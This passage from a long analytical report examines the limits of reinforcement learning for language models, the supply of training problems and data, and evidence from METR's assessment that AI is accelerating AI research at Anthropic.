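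On very hard problems this signal almost disappears. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used batches of 768 solutions, 16 for each of 48 problems. If the model's success rate were 1 in 10,000 on every problem, 93% of such batches would contain no correct solution, so the model would learn nothing from them. A single correct solution would take 10,000 attempts on average, or about 2 × 10^18 FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters that writes 14,000 tokens per attempt. With a success rate of 1 in 100, an average batch would contain about eight correct solutions. A better base model therefore makes RL on the same problems more productive from the start.

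A right-or-wrong verdict also carries little information. If the success rate is p, the average number of bits per verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail verdict on an answer carries an average of one bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1 in 100, and 0.0015 bits at 1 in 10,000. In pre-training, the model learns to predict every token. At a loss of 2 nats per token, the average token carries 2.9 bits, so 14,000 tokens carry about 40,000 bits. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training does. That ratio exaggerates the difference in what a model learns, because many of the bits in ordinary text describe arbitrary choices of wording, while a verdict directly concerns the skill being trained.

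### Whether RL adds ability

If RL adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve even with many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, with k up to 128 or 1,024, depending on the test. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with images.

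The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

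More training widened the difference. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL helps a model find solutions it could already reach, but makes it lose others. However, a model of the same size trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. Those solutions gave it information beyond what it could get from its own attempts and a checker.

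Some of the narrowing may come from the training set-up. Over the 450 steps, the model trained on a set of only 2,000 problems about 29 times, and its pass@1 on those problems reached 42.5%, far above its score on new ones. The team's comparison of six RL algorithms also shows less of a decline than the team's conclusion suggests. Three of the six slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new competition problems, and all six did on the easier MATH problems.

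The ProRL project reported the opposite result in 2025. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The trained model found solution strategies that its base model had not shown, and it improved most on tasks where the base model was weak.

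### Objections to counting solved problems

A high pass@k can include lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. They found the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

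In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They conclude that RL does promote correct reasoning, even though its rewards depend only on answers. Guessing could explain some of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but it cannot easily explain the results in programming.

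Averages can also hide newly solved problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed a fixed set of problems that the base model had not solved. During training, the model became able to solve a noticeable share of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so overall pass@256 fell. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight initial attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

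Part of such a gain can be chance. A model with a 1-in-500 chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. It would solve the problem in a fresh set of 256 attempts about 40% of the time without any further training. But chance does not explain why overall pass@256 rose when training concentrated on the hardest problems.

### Larger models and other tasks

The 2026 studies found that RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion on 48,000 mathematics problems. RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. This happened after only about two passes through the problems, so many repetitions of a small training set cannot fully explain it.

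On BoxNet, a type of puzzle the base models rarely solved, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on one programming test.

Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL could cause both effects just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance per attempt of solving a hard problem and a 1-in-200 chance of solving an easier one. With 1,024 attempts at each, its chances of solving them at least once are 10% and 99%. If training makes the right strategy ten times more likely on the hard problem, the 10% rises to 64%. If the same training cuts the success rate on the easier problem to 1 in 5,000, the 99% falls to 19%. A gain at k = 1,024 therefore does not prove that the model has learned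 a new strategy.

The team also compared the strategies directly, using 16 solutions from each model to each of 240 questions. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Some of these strategies were probably just rare before training, since one that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

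*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the clearest gain in a larger model. It used RL to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. Within 256 attempts per problem, the RL-trained model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for the model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. However, the starting model had already been fine-tuned on examples, so this was not a comparison with a raw base model. The lead also shrank from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had almost no problems left to solve.

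When RL begins may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL directly to a partly pre-trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, while RL after fine-tuning on worked examples mainly made existing solutions more likely. This pattern does not always hold, because *AuXSpec* found a wider range when RL followed fine-tuning, and Yue's team found a narrower one when it applied RL directly to base models. A k of 32 is also too small to rule out a crossover at larger k.

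RL seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve more often when the model acts in several steps, using tools or responding to what happens. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, under three RL algorithms. In one category of tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained model scored 33.5% with one attempt, against the base model's 36.3%, but was four points ahead with 64 attempts.

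*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of getting a long chain of reasoning right is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 90% raises the overall rate to 12%. Without learning any new kind of step, the model can now solve problems that were practically out of reach, and RL can use those successes for further training.

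For factual questions, the evidence favours Yue's interpretation. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL made models much more likely to produce a correct answer when given up to 64 attempts, but their advantage over the original models shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. RL seems to have made existing knowledge more accessible without adding much new knowledge. The same limit may apply to some parts of reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

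None of these models has more than 32 billion parameters, and the results follow no clear trend with size. The base model's success rate and the type of task predict the outcome better. Training can help self-improvement even when it only makes better use of abilities the model already has, because a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts instead of once in ten thousand can do work that was previously too expensive. But if the model stops producing rare solutions, the next round of training has less material to use.

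### Where more RL compute stops helping

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL results depend on compute, including 100,000 on a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured the average success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from a collection of 53,000. The results followed the same S-shaped curve that Bailey and colleagues later fitted to their self-play experiment. The curve applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems.

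The table gives the fitted values for four runs. Scout is a Llama 4 model with 16 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses about 17 billion parameters per token.

| Run | Highest average success rate (A) | GPU-hours to half the total gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard settings | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| 8 billion, up to 32,000 tokens per solution | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| 8 billion, larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 |
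| Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 |

The larger model's ceiling was higher by more than the margin of error, which repeated runs suggest is about two points. It also surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Scout differs from the smaller model in other ways besides size, including architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding parameters. It does show that a better starting model can reach a level of performance that further RL on a weaker one cannot. According to the fitted curve, the 100,000-GPU-hour run had made 93% of its total possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by the end.

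Allowing longer solutions and using larger batches also raised the ceiling, though the model took over four times as long to get halfway to it. The ceiling also depended on the loss function, which determines how rewards change the parameters, and on numerical precision. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so rounding errors, rather than the model or the problems, had caused the lower ceiling.

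Other choices mainly affected speed. Updating the solution-writing copies of the model continuously, without waiting for a full batch, let training reach nearly the same ceiling with less compute. Different ways of averaging the loss and scaling the rewards had little effect on the ceiling. Once the team had combined its best choices, removing any one of them usually changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error. Even the precision fix then made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped Scout.

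A measures average success, not the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts, so these ceilings do not settle the dispute about new abilities. The ceilings are also easy to misjudge from short runs. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law and an S-curve to the first half of their longest run. The power law predicted eventual success on 100% of problems, while the S-curve predicted 64.5%, close to where the run was levelling off.

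Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a straight line, on a logarithmic compute scale, to the first 200 steps of two runs. Both curves fitted almost perfectly. When the team extended the runs to 350 steps, the one on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that also included programming levelled off.

### What a given gain costs

Ord used charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to estimate how much compute is needed to improve their scores. Letting a model use 100 times as much compute when answering typically raised its score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying the RL compute by 100 raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so the full rise from 20% to 80% needed about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Results for o1 and its successor o3 fit this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase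 in RL compute.

He then asked how much more RL compute would match the gain from a new generation of GPT models, each of which had about 100 times the pre-training compute of the last. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, he assumed that this gain equals the gain from using about 1,000 times more compute to answer. RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as answering compute to produce the same gain, so it would have to grow a millionfold. This estimate is very sensitive to the assumed factor of 1,000, since Jones's Hex experiments imply a factor of about 225, which would lower the estimate to about 50,000-fold.

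The early increases in RL compute raised total training compute only modestly because RL started as a tiny share of it. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, 3.75% of its pre-training compute. From that level, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about a third, and the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training, so another tenfold increase in RL would multiply its total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the period when labs could scale up RL without greatly increasing total training compute was nearly over.

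Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that extra compute at answering time is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, but objects that the data on RL scaling is thin and that RL methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. RL can also let a model solve tasks that it couldn't solve with any amount of answering time. Khatri's precision fix supports the efficiency point because it raised the ceiling by nine points without more compute. Ord's multiples apply to a particular method, and a better method can change them.

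A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, draws a conclusion close to Ord's from the recent acceleration in the length of tasks that models can complete. It attributes much of this acceleration to the rapid growth of RL from a small base, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when RL takes up a large share of compute. Newer results do not show a common point at which gains from RL stop. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that training scores for its Muse Spark model kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. This trend is compatible with Ord's view, because each further gain of the same size still requires multiplying the compute.

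### The supply of problems

RL also runs out of useful problems as the model improves. Khatri's final recipe permanently removed any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts, which raised the asymptote. A larger model exhausts easy problems sooner but can learn from harder ones, so it needs a continuing supply of hard problems.

For tasks that take many steps, developers need an environment, a simulated setting in which a model can act and a program can score the result. A coding environment might contain a faulty program, the tools to edit it and hidden tests. According to an article in Transformer, spending on data from outside suppliers has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. The article gives no separate figure for environments. It also cites guesses that AI companies use around 20% of their compute to generate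 data, which would add billions of dollars of internal spending at each company.

Spending more money does not immediately increase the number of people who can build good environments. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that the need for human expertise severely limits production. His company builds tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing these tasks requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of top specialists is limited. McIntyre thinks the limits may eventually ease, but warns that rushing production now yields "slop".

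Models can already produce some parts of an environment. The specifications in *AuXSpec* are one example, because a precise statement of what a program must do can be used to test other programs. Models in the self-play experiments also wrote their own coding tasks. But a full environment needs realistic tasks, working tools and a scoring program that a model cannot easily exploit. McIntyre's account suggests that experts still do the difficult part, though it comes from a supplier with an interest in the value of human expertise.

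### Fields without cheap checks

Mathematics and programming suit RL because checking an answer costs almost nothing. One pass through Khatri's problems took about 1,000 steps, or 768,000 solutions. If checking each solution required a $100 laboratory test, that pass would cost about $77 million. Some answers also take too long to check. It may take years to see whether a company's strategy works, and even then luck and other people's decisions affect the result.

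In fields without automatically checkable answers, a developer can use a person or another model as the judge. Human judgement is expensive at this scale, and a model judge can miss errors, which is the same problem that limited self-judgement. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RL with verifiable rewards as confined to checkable tasks and proposes learning from expert demonstrations instead. This removes the need for an automatic checker, but the developer again depends on human-made data, which is scarce in many of these fields.

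Cheng and colleagues found that whether reasoning learned in mathematics carried over to other fields depended heavily on the model. After training on the same mathematics problems, the scores of their Qwen and Gemma models moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. Adding programming problems improved the Qwen model's programming but did not bring general gains. A developer therefore cannot assume that more training on checkable problems will make up for missing data in other fields.

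## AI systems that do AI research

The limits in the earlier experiments often changed when researchers changed the method. Kim and colleagues trained a better model on the same text by increasing weight decay, and Khatri's team raised the maximum performance of a reinforcement learning run by using more precise arithmetic. If AI systems could find such changes faster than people do, they might ease the data limit without new human text.

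### How research can make up for missing data

The most direct way for AI systems to ease the data limit is to find a learning algorithm that gets more from each token. The largest saving that Kim's team estimated would cover 2.4 years of growth in the demand for data. If researchers needed four years to find each saving of this size, demand would grow faster than the savings could offset. If AI doubled the pace of their work, they would find one every two years and could manage with a fixed stock of text. This assumes that later savings are as easy to find as earlier ones and that their effects multiply, which nobody has shown.

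AI systems could also build better filters. In the earlier example of repeated filtering, mistakes the filter could not detect limited the share of correct answers to 86%. If an automated researcher wrote a test that caught half of these mistakes, the limit would rise to 92%.

AI systems could also help create training tasks. In Self-Guided Self-Play, Bailey and colleagues had to develop the scoring criteria for invented problems themselves. An AI system that could do this well might cover far more subjects than a small human team, and might ease the shortage of experts who build training environments.

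All this work uses compute, because a developer can rarely tell whether a filter or training method helps without training models both with and without it. Kang's team trained over a thousand models to study rewritten web text, and Khatri's team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Transformer cites research finding that most R&D compute goes to data production and internal research, not final training runs.

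More compute can at least run the experiments, because a training run is a calculation and needs no laboratory or patients. Research on learning algorithms can therefore use compute to help make up for a shortage of text, and the supply of compute grows much faster than the supply of text. How well this works in practice depends on how much AI already speeds up research, and most public information about that has come from AI companies.

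### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

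The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, which left out the newest of its internal models, was 1.7.

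The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it does not cover the choice of method. Under other reasonable analyses, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

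METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute may still have grown a lot, but steady growth, such as quadrupling every year both before and after October 2025, would have kept the scores rising at the old rate if nothing else had changed.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's contribution, instead of 1.9 times. METR calls this share very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It still favours AI as the main cause today because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, a new store of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not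 explain why it has lasted.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and does not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. But they saw "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon. METR therefore observed a company whose people work faster with AI, not a closed loop of AI systems that build their successors.

METR saw no evidence that data would be a significant bottleneck preventing further progress in the next 12 months, and it reached the same conclusion about algorithms, training compute and compute for experiments. This is the closest thing to an inside answer on whether data limits are stopping a leading developer, but METR has little confidence in it, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The 12 months also end before 2028, when training datasets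 catch up with the stock of public text in the median projection of Villalobos and colleagues. Even without a bottleneck, Anthropic could be short of fresh text and be making up for it, at considerable expense, with purchased data, model-written text and training environments.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it into a single assessment.

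Some of the material Anthropic withheld bears directly on the data limit. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it could examine, which includes historical figures on algorithmic efficiency and improvements in data efficiency. Such figures could show how much less text, if any, Anthropic's newer models need to reach a given loss. Anthropic also withheld METR's detailed account of the bottlenecks.

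Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that an exact account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and would speed up other developers, increasing the risks that concern METR. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and says that many of its conclusions match his own.

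METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

The findings matter for a commitment by Anthropic, whose safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when AI is a plausible cause and progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)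 is more cautious and covers an earlier date. In it, METR finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Another cause for the same curve

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputes METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread started in 2024 on the forum LessWrong. Scores on Epoch's index also started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models alone. Scores for Anthropic's models did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. This later change appears in the ordinary index even without Anthropic's unreleased models.

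Each company therefore accelerated once, by a similar factor. The usual explanation for OpenAI's acceleration is large-scale reinforcement learning, since AI agents in 2024 were too weak to do much research. Nostalgebraist asks why the same explanation should not apply to Anthropic's acceleration, which came a year later.

This explanation fits METR's finding on compute if Anthropic moved a larger share of its training compute into reinforcement learning while the total grew at the usual rate. It also weakens the argument from persistence. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the new rate long after the initial change, so a lasting acceleration is not by itself evidence that AI systems doing research caused it. But OpenAI's staff also began using capable coding agents during that period, which may have helped sustain the rate. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and on compute in each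 area of training, which might settle the question, but Anthropic redacted the relevant evidence.

The two explanations have different consequences for the data limit. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, Ord's argument applies, and each further gain will eventually require multiplying the whole training budget. AI researchers could keep finding new methods after that point.

The shape of the curve can also be interpreted differently. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by another LessWrong user, redraws METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models. The remaining points fit quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR argues against a jump alone, but this interpretation combines a jump with a smaller acceleration. If this is right, part of the progress came from making the model larger.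 A few dozen benchmark scores cannot reliably separate the effect of model size from other causes of progress, particularly when the scores come from models of different sizes.

### From faster coding to faster research

Several other figures suggest much larger effects than a doubling, but they measure different things.

| Measure at Anthropic | Factor |
|---|---|
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 |
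| Code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Kwa's estimate of researchers' total effective output, from coding agents alone | more than 2 |
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 |

Anthropic's productivity estimates come from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimates had doubled within a few months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who finishes an experiment's code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the results.

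The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what eight times as much code would imply for research. In all of them, researchers' uplift exceeds a factor of two if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

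Claims of this kind are easier to judge with an exact definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the claimed fourfold gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between having its AI systems and having staff who, without AI, do four hours of work in every hour and don't tire. These staff would be faster at meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thinks a fourfold gain in this sense is very unlikely.

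AI systems show less impressive results on real research tasks than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. Its central measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than predicted by the AI 2027 scenario or by extrapolations of METR's benchmark results. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks needing tasks that a program can score as success or failure, which tend to be tidier than real work.

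Four months is a short period, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so this does not refute METR's estimate. The two findings are compatible because METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Together they fit the evidence from reinforcement learning, where models improved most on problems whose answers can be checked easily and reliably. Many research tasks, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, can't be checked this way.

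In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results from METR's tests of publicly available models. They conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### What OpenAI's published loss figures show

Benchmark scores combine the effects of pre-training, reinforcement learning and the tools a model can use. Pre-training loss shows the effect of data more directly, since scaling laws relate it to the amount of text. OpenAI has published pre-training loss figures for its models.

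In a post on 24 November 2026, METR rearranged OpenAI's figures for the models' perplexity. The post describes a recent acceleration in pre-training loss. The curve bends around March 2026.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, argues that public information largely explains the bend without any contribution from AI systems doing research. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply a backlog of ordinary human research and use the computing power it had accumulated. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and a later pre-trained model. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was enough time to increase scale again. gw does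 not claim to have proved this explanation, but considers it the baseline that any alternative must improve on.

If gw is right, the curve is mildly encouraging about data. After a long delay, OpenAI could still turn more compute into a lower loss, so the stock of text available to it had not made further scaling useless. But a fall in loss does not show where the improvement came from. The corrected Chinchilla formula makes the difficulty clear for a model with 70 billion parameters and a trillion tokens:

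| Change | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.984 | 7.27 |
| Ten times the parameters, same text | 1.939 | 6.95 |
| Ten times the text, same parameters | 1.935 | 6.92 |

Perplexity could fall from 7.27 to about 6.9 because the developer found ten times as much text, or because it had no more text and built a larger model. A better learning algorithm could also produce the same fall without more text or a larger model. An outsider who saw only the fall could not tell which had happened. The cause matters for future progress because enlarging the model again on the same text would bring much less improvement.

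How much the loss falls also depends on the test text. In the experiment by Roberts and colleagues with a 22-billion-parameter model, training on rewrites greatly lowered the loss on programming languages but hardly changed it on ordinary edited text. A company that adds more code to its training data can therefore report a falling average loss even if its models predict other text no better than before.

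A developer would need to publish several figures besides loss by date to show whether it is overcoming a data limit: the number of fresh tokens used to train each model, the number of passes over them, the share of model-written text, and the compute used for training and for generating text. A series of models trained on the same fresh text with increasing compute would be better evidence. If their loss levelled off, that level would show how much models could learn from the text with the methods available. If a later series levelled off at a lower loss, that would show that research had enabled models to learn more from the same text.

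### When more researchers stop helping

Suppose AI does provide a practically unlimited supply of research labour. Progress could still depend on how many experiments the company can run. Economists describe the relationship with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula is

Y = [½ · L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is the pace of progress, L is research labour and C is compute for experiments. All three start at 1. The formula would divide by zero at σ = 1, but its limit there is √(L · C). The table shows how Y changes as L grows and C stays at 1.

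| Research labour | Poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | σ = 1 | Good substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

The three cases give almost the same result when labour doubles, but diverge when labour becomes abundant. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, the first tenfold increase in labour raises the pace of research by 82% and the next by 9%, and adding researchers can never more than double the original pace. The company would then need more compute. Doubling the compute for experiments would raise the ceiling from two to four times the original pace. If labour and compute are good substitutes, a hundred times as much labour makes research thirty times faster on the same chips.

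Research labor could substitute well for compute because skilled researchers waste fewer experiments. They find bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early, and choose small tests that predict what a large model will do. Labor may substitute poorly when only a large run can answer the question. Comparing four epochs of training with one on a 7-billion-parameter model would take two runs of about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP each. A budget of 10^25 FLOP allows about 400 runs of this size, but only four of the equivalent runs at 70 billion parameters. Adding AI researchers could improve the plans for those four runs but would not make a fifth possible within the same budget.

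Past data has not settled which case is closer to reality. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from records of leading AI companies for 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implies that labour and compute are good substitutes. A second version, which accounts for experiments near the size of the leading models needing more compute as those models grow, implies that they are poor substitutes. The answer thus depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Small experiments may not be enough for studying data limits, since the scaling laws for repeated text agree at 600 million parameters but diverge widely at 70 billion.

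Anthropic's figures are also too uncertain to show whether σ is closer to 0.5 or 1. If employees do twelve times as much work, the formula predicts a pace of 1.85 with σ = 0.5 and 3.46 with σ = 1. The first is close to the measured 1.9. But the twelvefold figure is the weakest number in METR's assessment, Anthropic's compute was growing at the same time, and the formula's equal weights are an assumption. If labour actually increased about fourfold, σ = 1 would fit just as well.

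Automated researchers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. A company that uses half its research compute to run AI researchers has half left for their experiments, generating training text and reinforcement learning.

### Whether AI can learn to learn from less

According to Transformer, Tom Davidson's hope that AI will solve sample efficiency quickly depends on AI mastering AI research first, which he expects because code is checkable and the experts work in the same building. AI would then find a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples. Davidson expects this algorithm to carry over to other fields, so a system that had learned law efficiently would not have to start from nothing in medicine. He also expects companies to pay for whatever data is still needed.

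Research on sample efficiency is unusually well suited to automation. A developer can take a small, fixed set of text, train a model on it with any method and measure the loss on other text. The score is objective and needs no human judge, as in the Q Labs competition. An AI system could practise on this problem today without new human data. Scale is again the weak point, because data savings measured on 100 million tokens may not hold at ten trillion, and checking that takes large experiments.

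Tom Reed objects that much of the experience that research requires, such as knowing how to coordinate dozens of projects at once, exists only in people's heads. A more efficient learner would need fewer records of such work, but it would still need some, and collecting them would take months or years. Reed expects the accumulated delays to lengthen the process by several years.

Simulated practice only partly overcomes the data limits. To write a realistic simulation of a chip factory, a model needs information about how the factory behaves when something goes wrong, which is what the simulation is supposed to provide. This problem hardly arises in mathematics and code, because a program can check the result.

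Davidson and Reed disagree most sharply about who would discover the new learning algorithm that Davidson is counting on. Learning as efficiently as people do will probably take a new approach, not another adjustment of weight decay, and Reed thinks automated researchers would be worst at inventing new paradigms. METR's findings support Reed for now, since AI at Anthropic still contributes mainly through people who supply the experience that the models lack. The findings also show that Davidson's process could begin before AI can work alone. If AI assistance really has doubled the pace of research, human researchers might find the new algorithm sooner, and AI would not have to invent it.

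Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI development, accepts that AI improves AI but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. His *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) lists three requirements for recursive self-improvement: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each generation must bring larger gains than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, with more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute.

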